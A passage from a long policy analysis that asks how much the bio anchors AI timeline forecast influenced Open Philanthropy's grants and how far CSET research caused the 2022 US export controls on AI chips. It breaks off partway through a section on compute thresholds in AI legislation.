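Most people who forecast AI now expect it sooner than the 2020 median. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Alexander puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and attributes most of the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Drawing on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later model and on data from Epoch AI, Alexander finds that growth in spending and hardware prices was fairly close to what Cotra expected, but that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, where Cotra had expected about 1.3 times.

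Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less computation, which implies a halving time of about 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving times to between 2 and 3.5 years, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative task that no system yet performs. The main problem was the study's figure itself, because even a 16-month halving time implies a yearly improvement of only about 1.7 times, well short of threefold. Later work found that algorithmic progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

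The medium-horizon example shows how much this matters. The largest training run in 2020, for OpenAI's GPT-3, used about 10^23 FLOP, so the requirement was 3 × 10^11 times larger. Alexander puts expected growth at 3.6 times a year, counting spending, hardware and algorithms together. At that rate, the gap would close in about 21 years, in 2041. At the actual rate of 10.7 times a year, it would close in about 11 years, in 2031. The 2031 date ignores Cotra's limit on algorithmic improvement, which threefold progress a year would reach in a little over six years. With the limit, the date is about 2035. Crox ran the fuller calculation on the later model and got 2030.

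Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress got the least attention of any part of the model. Two critics noticed the weakness early. In a critique mainly about hardware, the blogger Nostalgebraist remarked on how little support the estimate of algorithmic progress had. Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to run the safety group Apollo Research, objected that Cotra made the model overconfident by using single values for quantities such as the halving times. A range of halving times would have put more probability on early dates, perhaps enough to matter to a funder.

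None of this shows that the 2020 forecast was false. In a reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Matthew Barnett points out that Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20% to 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Barnett expects this around 2045 and still finds a median of 2050 reasonable. AI systems in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but the world economy is growing far more slowly than Cotra's definition requires.

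### When a forecast can change a grant

A forecast can be accurate and useless to a funder, or badly wrong and harmless, because it affects a choice only when it moves a probability across the point where one option overtakes another. Suppose a funder can afford one of two grants. Grant A is worth 10 if AI comes soon and 1 if it comes late. Grant B is worth 2 if AI comes soon and 3 if it comes late. If the chance of "soon" is p, the expected values are:

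A: 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

B: 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

A is better when 1 + 9p is more than 3 − p, which happens when p is above 20%.

| Chance that AI comes soon | Value of A | Value of B | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 2.9 | B |
| 15% | 2.35 | 2.85 | B |
| 30% | 3.7 | 2.7 | A |

If a report raises the funder's estimate from 10% to 15%, the funder makes the same grant it would have made without the report. An increase from 15% to 30% changes the decision and raises the expected value of the money from 2.7 to 3.7.

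The threshold depends on the grants. Suppose that grant A is worth 30 if AI comes soon, because few other people are preparing for that case and a small amount of work would achieve a lot. Then A is better whenever p is above about 7%. A funder who starts at 10% should choose A and should still choose it at 15% or 30%, so underestimating the chance of early AI threefold would not lead to the wrong grant.

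A funder can estimate what a forecast is worth before paying for it. In the original example, suppose the funder starts at 15% and thinks a study is equally likely to return 5% or 25%. Without the study, the funder would choose B, worth 2.85. After a low result, the funder would still choose B, now worth 2.95, and after a high result would switch to A, worth 3.25. These average 3.1, so the study adds 0.25. If the only possible results were 12% and 18%, the study would add nothing, because the funder would choose B either way.

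A median date is a poor summary for this purpose. Lawsen, commenting on a discussion of AI timelines, notes that moving the median by two years changes the probability for any given date by only a few percentage points, and suggests asking which strategies would have helped if AI arrives in, say, 2030. Most funders also make many grants at once, so a changed forecast might move money between grants gradually, but the threshold still applies to the marginal grant.

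### What the funder already believed in 2016

Open Philanthropy had a view on timelines four years before Cotra's report. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%. Berger (2025), who now leads Open Philanthropy, quotes this in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* as an early judgement that has held up well. He adds that the organisation had been supporting AI safety work since 2015.

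Karnofsky also wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area without this probability estimate, but that holding this view was "important to prioritize the cause as highly as we're planning to". This is unusually good evidence about a funder's reasoning because Karnofsky wrote it at the time, before anyone was arguing about Cotra's report, and specified which parts of the decision depended on the forecast.

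Karnofsky estimated in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and Cotra's 2020 report put the chance at about 15%. On those numbers, the report confirmed a belief that Open Philanthropy was already acting on, so it can't explain why the organisation entered the field or made AI a high priority.

Karnofsky's later statements suggest that the report didn't move that belief far, either. In a reply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he calls a post from November 2021 the best public record of his views, both then and "broadly for several years before that too". The post gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, two in three by 2100 and, once again, at least 10% by 2036. His 2036 estimate could still have changed somewhat, since "at least 10%" fits both 12% and 25%. But if the report had changed his mind, he probably would have said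 so.

The same figures count somewhat against the complaint that Cotra made the funder too relaxed. Cotra's median was ten years earlier than Karnofsky's. If Karnofsky had relied on personal judgement alone, Open Philanthropy's working date might have been later than 2050.

### The dispute over long timelines

Eliezer Yudkowsky has the opposite worry, that the report did influence decisions and made them worse. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began warning about human extinction from AI long before most other organisations. In December 2021 he published a long critique of biological anchors, arguing that the amount of computation in brains is little help in estimating how much an AI would need, and that if the current approach was going to take until 2050, researchers would probably find a new one well before then.

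Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the model was a tool for informing views on timelines, not a comprehensive forecast. In his retrospective, Alexander writes that no new approach has replaced the one Cotra was extrapolating, and that progress has been about as smooth and measurable as the model assumed. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that 2050 was probably too late.

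In December 2025 Yudkowsky alleged that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had held badly mistaken beliefs about when AI would arrive and how likely it was to be catastrophic, and that these beliefs controlled funding. (Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of them work on AI.) Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff saying in person that two reports, Cotra's and one by Joe Carlsmith, represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises. Carlsmith's report, on power-seeking AI, put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%.

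Yudkowsky invited insiders to refute this with evidence that, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people who expected AI within 30 years or put the risk of ruin above 10% had real power over substantial funding. He would not accept internal debate or published concessions that AI might come by 2036 as evidence.

The charge against Oxford held up poorly. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord ran an exercise in which staff of the Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability curve for the arrival of human-level AI. Eight people's median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle of the group was 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that people around Open Philanthropy also tended to expect AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report.

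Several people with inside knowledge defended the grants. Rohin Shah, who had worked at a Berkeley research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, accepted most of Yudkowsky's description. He thought it fair to say that, around 2020, the organisation had a median forecast of about 30 years and saw roughly a 10% risk of ruin. But he doubted that these beliefs much affected grants for technical research, because people nearly always prefer to prepare for early and dangerous AI, the cases they can most easily influence.

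Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, made the same argument more strongly. He believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's figures, and quoted Karnofsky's 2016 statement in support. A funder that did only what was best if AI came late and carried little risk would have made very different grants.

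This is the low-threshold case from the example. If a grant for early AI is worth 30, a 7% chance of early AI is enough for a funder to choose it, and the funder's median date hardly matters. The argument is sound, but it reduces the credit Cotra's report deserves, because if the grants were right at any probability above 7%, they did not need a 200-page model to justify them.

Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, objected more generally that a good decision doesn't have to rest on a good prediction. A trader may know whether to buy a share and how to limit losses without a precise forecast of its price. In those years Karnofsky spent considerable time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if AI was ten, five or three years away. A 10% to 50% chance by 2036 seemed like plenty of reason for urgency. Karnofsky now gives better than even odds by about 2031 and concedes that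 the old timelines may count as bad, but denies that acting on shorter ones would have improved the grants. Many of the people who held shorter timelines wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy, or wanted Open Philanthropy to spend as fast as it could.

All four have a reputation at stake. Karnofsky is defending decisions made under his own leadership, Shah and Shlegeris worked at organisations that Open Philanthropy supported, and Yudkowsky's institute would have liked more money. Karnofsky's concession about timelines is the most credible part of the defence because it goes against his interest. Shlegeris's claim about where most of the money went is the most relevant, but Shlegeris admitted giving evidence for only part of the argument.

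Yudkowsky was not persuaded. When a funder tells applicants that AI is probably far off and probably won't kill everyone, but offers to pay for some papers just in case, he expects it to get papers that do more harm than good. His claim is about the content of the work, since a researcher funded to study the early arrival of AI can still write cautious papers after guessing what the funder likes. Shah recalled an Open Philanthropy employee refusing to reveal a belief so that grantees wouldn't tailor their views to it. The refusal shows that the organisation saw the danger, but not whether it avoided it.

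### What the grants show

Grant records can't settle whether the biological anchors report changed Open Philanthropy's decisions, but some of the grants narrow the question. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which Karnofsky discusses in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky*, was one of the most disputed decisions in the funder's history. The grant came at least three years before Cotra's draft, so the report played no part in it.

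MIRI's funding is harder for the defenders to explain. A participant in the debate cites Open Philanthropy's write-up of a grant to MIRI, according to which staff chose the bottom of a range from $500,000 to $1.5 million, partly because of the signal a larger grant would send. If so, concern about how others would interpret its support cost MIRI up to $1 million. That fits Yudkowsky's picture of a funder anxious about respectability, but it doesn't show that a forecast affected the decision, because a funder that expected AI in ten years could have had the same concern.

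It is also unclear whether more money for MIRI would have done more good. A commenter on *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, notes that a larger grant in 2016 would have funded MIRI's plan at the time to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team.

Berger provides the best official evidence on whether Open Philanthropy spent too little. The organisation committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and Berger now thinks it moved too slowly. The main reasons Berger gives are trouble finding qualified senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. Berger adds that the organisation was slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive, but does not mention a belief that advanced AI was far off. The date forecast in 2020 is also unlikely to explain the 2024 spending, because Cotra's own median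 had been 2040 or earlier since 2022.

Timelines matter more directly to how fast a foundation should spend. If a funder spreads its money evenly over 30 years and transformative AI arrives after ten, two thirds of the money will be unspent. Berger wrote in March 2025 that timelines seemed to have shortened, so a central and open question for Open Philanthropy was whether to advise its main donor to spend significantly faster. The answer would depend heavily on whether there were enough good grants to make. If Cotra's long median did harm, it was most likely by slowing spending before 2022. Karnofsky disagrees, and says that even if AI were a year away, pushing harder to make grants in those years would not have been better.

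The grants database is also incomplete. Berger notes that it generally leaves out money the organisation directs from other donors. In the December 2025 debate, one participant had searched it for an AI forecasting project run by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher, and found nothing. Steinhardt replied that Open Philanthropy had paid for the project, probably by paying the forecasting company directly. A search for grants that resulted from Cotra's report could miss some in the same way. It would also miss all rejected applications, which Yudkowsky's complaint is largely about.

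Bayes' rule gives a rough probability that, without the report, Open Philanthropy's AI grants would have been noticeably different by the end of 2022. A starting probability of 50% is fair for a report that the funder commissioned. Karnofsky's 2016 statement shows that the funder already held a similar belief and was acting on it. Suppose such a statement is 20% likely if the report made a difference and 60% likely if it didn't. In the same two cases, the insiders' denials might be 30% and 60% likely, and Yudkowsky's memory of being told that the report would govern funding 40% and 20% likely. The three Bayes factors are then 1/3, 1/2 and 2, which multiply to 1/3 and reduce the probability to 25%. For someone who distrusts the insiders entirely, their factor drops out and the probability is 40%. Shlegeris relied on the 2016 statement, so the first two factors overlap somewhat, which supports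 a figure between 25% and 40%.

Cotra later managed Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety, which makes the forecast's influence harder to judge. She left that role in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility of transformative AI within a few years. More than a year of work on the model must have affected how she judged applications, even if she had no need to cite her own report. But she would have brought much the same knowledge and judgement to the job after a less formal study of the subject, so the published forecast deserves less credit than she does.

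### Forecasters who used the model

There is better evidence that the forecast influenced other forecasters than that it influenced grants. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built the most direct successor. Cotra's 2020 model treated algorithmic progress as a steady trend, and Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of AI research, speeding up the arrival of better systems. According to Alexander, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

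Davidson also estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. A funder might care more about this estimate than about the median, since three years leaves very little time to start new research projects after the danger has become obvious.

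Davidson's report came out in early 2023, two months after ChatGPT. Someone who worked on the engineering said in the December 2025 debate that the basic model had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for research that pointed to shorter timelines during the period Yudkowsky asked about, even though the publication date might suggest that it held the work back until such timelines became respectable. This counts against the idea that Cotra's median was official doctrine, but it does not meet Yudkowsky's standard, which requires control over grants.

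Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the clearest testimony that the model changed somebody's mind. He went through Cotra's spreadsheet and replaced each value that seemed wrong to him. He mainly disagreed with Cotra's estimate of the computation required in 2020, which he thought was too high. His changes produced a median of around 2030. Kokotajlo says that experimenting with the model shifted his intuitions, rather than the reverse, but admits that this is hard to establish.

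One reason Yudkowsky distrusts the method is that a person can get either 2030 or 2050 from the same spreadsheet. He suspects that people start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match. Kokotajlo agrees that people often do this, but defends it as a way of stating and refining their intuitions. Both points seem right. Kokotajlo had to choose the values himself, but the spreadsheet showed which disagreements would move the date by decades and which would barely matter.

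Kokotajlo's date also happens to match the one Crox got by putting Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model, though for different reasons. Kokotajlo had lowered the amount of computation required, whereas Epoch AI had found that effective computing power was growing faster than Cotra expected.

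## Whether research caused the US export controls on AI chips

Cotra's forecast treats computing power as the main limit on what AI can do. If that is right, a government that controls the supply of advanced chips can hold back AI development in a country that has to import them. On 7 October 2022 the United States introduced export controls intended to do this to China. Defenders of AI strategy research cite the controls as one of its largest successes, because CSET researchers had argued for controls on chip technology and several then helped design the policy from inside the White House.

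### What the rules did

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which American products need an export licence. Its head, Alan Estevez, explained the new rules three weeks later at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The main parts, according to the transcript in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), were these:

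- Companies needed a licence to sell China the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputers. This included chips made abroad with American software or equipment, so a Chinese company could no longer design such a chip and have it made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.
- Chinese factories could not get American tools for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for the more advanced kinds of memory chip. (Fewer nanometres means a newer and denser chip.) Factories in China that belonged to companies from allied countries got case-by-case decisions.
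- Chinese toolmakers could not get American parts for building such tools themselves.
- "US persons" could no longer help to run the advanced production lines, for example by calibrating a machine.
- BIS tightened existing restrictions on 28 Chinese firms that develop supercomputers.

Under the export controls, China could still make older chips, such as those in washing machines. But *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations", and CSIS (2025) describes it as the reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy.

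### The chokepoint argument

CSET opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Carrick Flynn, one of its researchers, had argued at Oxford in 2017 that most concrete AI policy should wait. In February 2020 Flynn published a CSET brief, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, that called for tighter controls on chip technology. CSET also identified lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as a key constraint on China's ability to make advanced chips. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones.

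*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) gives the fullest version of the argument. Producing an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps in many countries. China could get several of the necessary inputs, which Khan calls chokepoints, only from the United States and its allies. American companies held 96% of the market for chip-design software, for instance, and CSET expected China to need at least a decade to build a commercial version of the most advanced lithography machine. China was spending $15 billion a year on chip subsidies, but the recipients used them to buy foreign tools. If these countries withheld the tools, China would have to keep importing its best chips.

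Khan wanted China to stay dependent so that the United States and its allies could refuse chips to China's armed forces and surveillance agencies while selling to everyone else.

Khan also worked out what different limits on chipmaking tools would achieve and what they would cost the companies that sell them:

| Controls cover tools for chips at or below | Cost of using chips outside the limit, compared with 5 nm chips | Chinese equipment market covered, 2021 projection |
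|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | Less than twice | $0 |

A limit at 5 nm would have cost toolmakers nothing and achieved little. Moving the limit from 28 nm to 16 nm would have saved them from losing $6.4 billion in sales and still left China with chips five times as costly to use. Khan thought a limit at either 28 nm or 16 nm would stay effective longer than one at 45 nm, where China already had substantial capacity.

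### Recommendations and rules compared

| Subject | Khan's recommendation, January 2021 | Rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Refuse licences for advanced tools | The same, with a limit at 14 nm for logic chips |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Possibly exempt them if they obey the controls | Case-by-case decisions |
| Parts for making tools | Control inputs to the most advanced lithography machines | Control American parts for advanced tools generally |
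| Skilled help | Control technical data, which would also stop repairs | Bar US persons from helping |
| AI chips | Monitor sales, refuse dangerous users, allow civilian use | Normally refuse the best chips to every buyer in China |
| Chips made abroad with US technology | Control them only if allies won't cooperate | Control them from the start |
| Allies | Act together | Act first, then persuade the Netherlands and Japan |
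| Materials, such as light-sensitive chemicals | Control them | Absent from Estevez's summary |
| Rented computing power | Vet large purchases | No limit |

The equipment rules follow Khan's advice closely. This is only moderate evidence of influence, because 14 to 16 nm was an obvious place for a limit. China's leading chipmaker had just reached 14 nm, in small volumes.

The rules on chips contradict the paper's advice. Khan advised the government to broadly permit chip exports for peaceful commercial uses, and warned that wide chip controls could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry. The government instead banned exports of the best AI chips to all of China.

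The policy's opponents were closer to Khan's paper on this point than the policy's supporters were. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia 2026), which draws on interviews with 33 former officials, reports that the Treasury wanted to keep China dependent on American technology to give the United States more leverage in AI negotiations. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, also took a more liberal view of export controls than the White House staff did.

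Khan wrote that controlling its own tools would give the United States "skin in the game" and encourage the Dutch and Japanese to join. Estevez used the same phrase to defend acting alone. This is weak evidence that Khan influenced him, because the phrase is common and Estevez said the allies themselves kept asking for the United States to have skin in the game.

### From CSET to the White House

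Jason Matheny, CSET's director, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2021 he became President Biden's deputy assistant for technology and national security. Tarun Chhabra moved from CSET to run technology policy at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Khan and another CSET author, Ben Buchanan, also joined the administration. Chris McGuire, who had directed research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, joined too.

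The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Several call Chhabra a key architect of the controls who secured the cooperation of the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, says CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions in working out possible policies.

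Chivvis and Hsia date the NSC's technology strategy paper to the summer of 2021 and the first plan for the controls to late 2021. Estevez took over BIS in spring 2022 and told CNAS that the rules were part of a review of China policy he had announced to Congress that July. He was therefore carrying out a plan the White House had begun. He never mentioned CSET's research, but this proves little, because an official defending a new rule has no reason to say who thought of it. He gave a national security justification, which the rule also needed.

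The effect of the research is hard to separate from that of the people, since Khan both wrote the main paper and worked on the policy. Without the papers, Matheny, Chhabra and Khan would still have known how the chip industry worked and would probably have proposed similar equipment controls. If the papers had existed but their authors had stayed at Georgetown, somebody else in the White House would have had to find the argument and believe it. That person would also have had to defend it for more than a year against the Treasury and what one NSC official called a "scorched-earth campaign" by companies such as Nvidia, which few officials do for a report they have only read.

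The second Trump administration provides a rough test. In 2025 CSET's papers were still available, but the administration closed the NSC's technology directorate, and BIS lost at least 30% of its staff working on export policy and licences. Former officials told The Wire China that this loss of expertise left policy on Chinese technology "at the whim of the president". That August, he let Nvidia resume sales of a restricted chip. The test is imperfect because the president also wanted a trade deal and had been listening to Nvidia's chief executive. Still, it suggests that the papers had little influence without officials who believed them.

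The research still deserves some credit for what the researchers did in office. Chivvis and Hsia report that many of Biden's technology advisers developed their thinking at places like CSET, and years of studying the supply chain probably made them better at designing controls. But The Wire China reports that the team had instructions to start on equipment controls during the presidential transition, so Biden's advisers may have already wanted the policy and hired people who could deliver it.

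### Other causes

The first Trump administration had used chip controls against individual Chinese companies. In 2018 it cut off ZTE, a telecoms firm that had broken sanctions, and the firm halted most of its business until the president relented. In 2019 it restricted sales to Huawei, with little success, because suppliers could ship goods from outside the United States. In 2020 it closed this gap by extending American rules to chips made abroad with American tools. It also restricted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch to stop selling China the best lithography machines. According to CSIS, the measures against Huawei and SMIC aimed to stop them from making chips more advanced than 10 nm.

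Given these precedents, some further controls were probably coming anyway. The precedents also show that policy influenced research. Khan cites TSMC's compliance with the 2020 Huawei rule as proof that a unilateral control on foreign-made chips could work. McGuire similarly says that researchers saw a chokepoint and the Trump administration demonstrated that the government had the legal tools to use it.

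The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended export controls in a 750-page report to Congress in 2021. The commission would have made the case without CSET, so the outcome might have been much the same without CSET's papers. But the commission and CSET were not independent, because Matheny was also a member of the commission. Someone judging the whole field would count the commission's report as AI strategy research, while someone judging a grant to CSET would treat it as an alternative explanation for the controls.

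The commission had advised staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, rejected such a limited goal and said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The speech can't have caused the controls, since the plan for them was already almost a year old, but the change of goal affected how far they went. Chivvis and Hsia trace the new goal to a technical argument that a large number of older chips would soon match the computing power of the newest ones, so a fixed gap of two generations would not protect the American lead in AI.

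Concern about China's military is a better rival explanation. Estevez said the rules were purely about national security and pointed to radar, precision-guided weapons and AI used to suppress China's own population. In Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, Miller adds that the government was very worried about Taiwan and had few ways to affect China's military strength over five to ten years. This explains why officials wanted to act, but not why they chose a countrywide ban, since existing policy tried to block military buyers while allowing trade with civilian ones. Dean Ball, who helped write the second Trump administration's AI plan, rejects the military explanation and thinks the controls were really about economic competition.

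### Existence, timing, scope and AI focus

The research and its authors probably had less effect on whether the United States imposed major new chip controls at all than on other parts of the decision. Both parties in Congress wanted to restrict China's technology, the Trump administration had set the precedents, and the Pentagon was alarmed.

The timing depended more on the authors. A crisis also helped. In August 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with missiles and warships. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, Nvidia's new flagship chip. But Estevez thought the rules might be the most complex BIS had ever issued, and nobody could have drafted them in the two months after Pelosi's visit. As in Kingdon's account of policy windows, the people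 with a finished proposal could use the opportunity. Without them, the administration might have taken a smaller step and needed another year for the rest.

The scope of the final policy differs too much from the published recommendations for the papers to explain it. The White House team chose to act without allies and to cover every Chinese buyer. According to The Wire China, the original plan covered equipment, and chips were added later.

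The controls' focus on AI is the best evidence that strategy research made a difference. Earlier controls had targeted particular companies and 5G telecoms, whereas Khan had proposed in January 2021 to monitor and control the chips needed to train cutting-edge AI systems. Chivvis and Hsia report that the NSC team believed AI capabilities would keep rising with computing power, so a small early restriction would have a large effect later. The White House acted on this belief nearly two months before ChatGPT's release, when few politicians were thinking about large AI models. The team also consulted the leading AI companies informally, so the belief may have come partly from them.

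The rough estimates below combine these judgements. In the order listed, a clear difference means no major new controls by the end of 2024, a delay of at least a year, substantially narrower rules, and no countrywide ban on AI chips by the end of 2023.

| Part of the decision | Chance of a clear difference without CSET's papers | Without the papers and their authors in government |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 5% | 15% |
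| Timing | 10% | 50% |
| Scope | 15% | 50% |
| AI focus | 20% | 60% |

Someone who thinks Sullivan would have found equally determined staff elsewhere would need to lower the figures in the right-hand column by perhaps half. The columns would still differ, because almost all the evidence of influence is about what the former researchers did in office.

### What happened to the rules

For about a year, the first version of the chip ban stopped China from buying Nvidia's flagship chips but not close substitutes. It covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips, and the speed limit was 600 gigabytes a second. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Nvidia made versions of its best products for China, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data at 400 and 300 gigabytes a second. BIS later concluded that such chips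 were nearly as good for training AI models.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-speed test and extended the controls to chips with as little as a third of the processing power of the original limit, if the chips were small enough for that power. A buyer can link many weaker chips together, so a limit on each chip achieves little if the permitted ones are almost as good. Commerce had wanted to let Nvidia sell a chip equivalent to the A800, but the other departments and the White House refused. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, and added 140 companies to its restricted list.

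In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a framework for controlling AI chip sales worldwide. It was meant to stop China from getting chips through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it had rescinded the rule, arguing that the rule hurt American companies' sales to the rest of the world.

Policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from such sales. In December 2025, the president announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25%. So even if research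 led to the 2022 ban, the ban weakened considerably within about three years.

The US tightened its policy again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been legally renting computing power on restricted chips in other countries. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that a BIS rule of 19 November treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, and gives companies until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their customers. Khan had recommended vetting large cloud purchases nearly six years earlier. But by 2026 the practice was well known and smuggling was in the news, so Khan's paper probably deserves little credit for the rule.

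### The case that the controls worked

China is short of advanced chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told lawmakers in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 of them that year, far fewer than its companies wanted. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, so the supply of chips is a likelier cause of the gap than the supply of power. McGuire also argues, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that there are signs the controls are working. He helped design the controls, so his judgement needs support from data like these.

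Smuggling is evidence for both sides. The consultancy SemiAnalysis calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is enough power for roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long maintained that there was no evidence of diversion, but he told the Senate in December 2026 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Smuggling on this scale is a serious failure of enforcement, but Chinese buyers would probably not pay smugglers if they could get equally good chips at home.

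None of this shows how much of the shortage the 2022 rules caused. Dutch limits on lithography machines began in 2019, and SMIC was already under restrictions. The 2022 rules caused only the shortage beyond what those earlier limits would have caused, and for AI chips that addition was small until late 2023, when BIS closed the gap that had allowed sales of the A800. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024.

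### The case that they backfired

Treasury officials had warned that a ban would push China to build its own chip industry, leaving it less dependent on the United States and nearly as capable. Some evidence supports this. Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip from SMIC in 2023, although the controls were supposed to hold China at 14 to 16 nm. SMIC made the chip on older lithography machines by printing each layer in several passes. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* notes that Huawei expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the restrictions helped Huawei and its Chinese rivals in a way that subsidies never could.

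The ban on Nvidia's best products must have helped Huawei find customers, whose spending helps fund the development of better chips. The controls don't explain all of Huawei's growth, though, because China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. Higher revenue in a protected market also doesn't show that Huawei can supply what China needs.

The criticism that best fits the record is that the controls were half-hearted. A speaker quoted by The Wire China says the worst possible policy is to keep telling China it must not advance while still selling it the equipment to do so. China then has every reason to replace American suppliers and the means to do it. The speaker thinks the October 2022 rules had this effect in practice. If so, the fault was partly in the compromises that followed the research. Khan had wanted the Dutch and Japanese to join before the United States acted,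 but they agreed only in January 2023, and their restrictions remained looser than the American ones.

The controls also did diplomatic harm. China responded over the following years by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. Chivvis and Hsia list the controls, along with Pelosi's visit and the war in Ukraine, among three disputes that put US relations with China into a deepening crisis in 2022. Khan had hoped that control over chips could discourage a race in which developers neglect safety, but a policy of keeping the largest possible lead may encourage one.

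Both cases could be right about different years. Suppose the controls halve the computing power available to Chinese AI developers until 2030, but from then on leave China with 20% more than it would otherwise have had, because its own chip industry has grown. The controls would then have worked if the decisive AI systems arrive before 2030, but backfired if they arrive in 2045.

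## Compute thresholds and chip location checks in legal texts

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which the law gives a model's developer extra duties, such as reporting to the government. Because the threshold is a number, its origin should be easier to trace than that of the chip controls.

### Why lawmakers count training compute

A legislature that wants to regulate only the most dangerous AI models needs a way to identify them, preferably before release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for using the amount of compute used in training. Testing what a model can do is more direct, but it is costly and can't begin until the model exists. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, because a run on tens of thousands of chips has to be planned. They also can't easily avoid the threshold by using less compute,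 since that generally makes the model less capable. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies. At optimistic 2024 prices, the final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the adjustments. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives:

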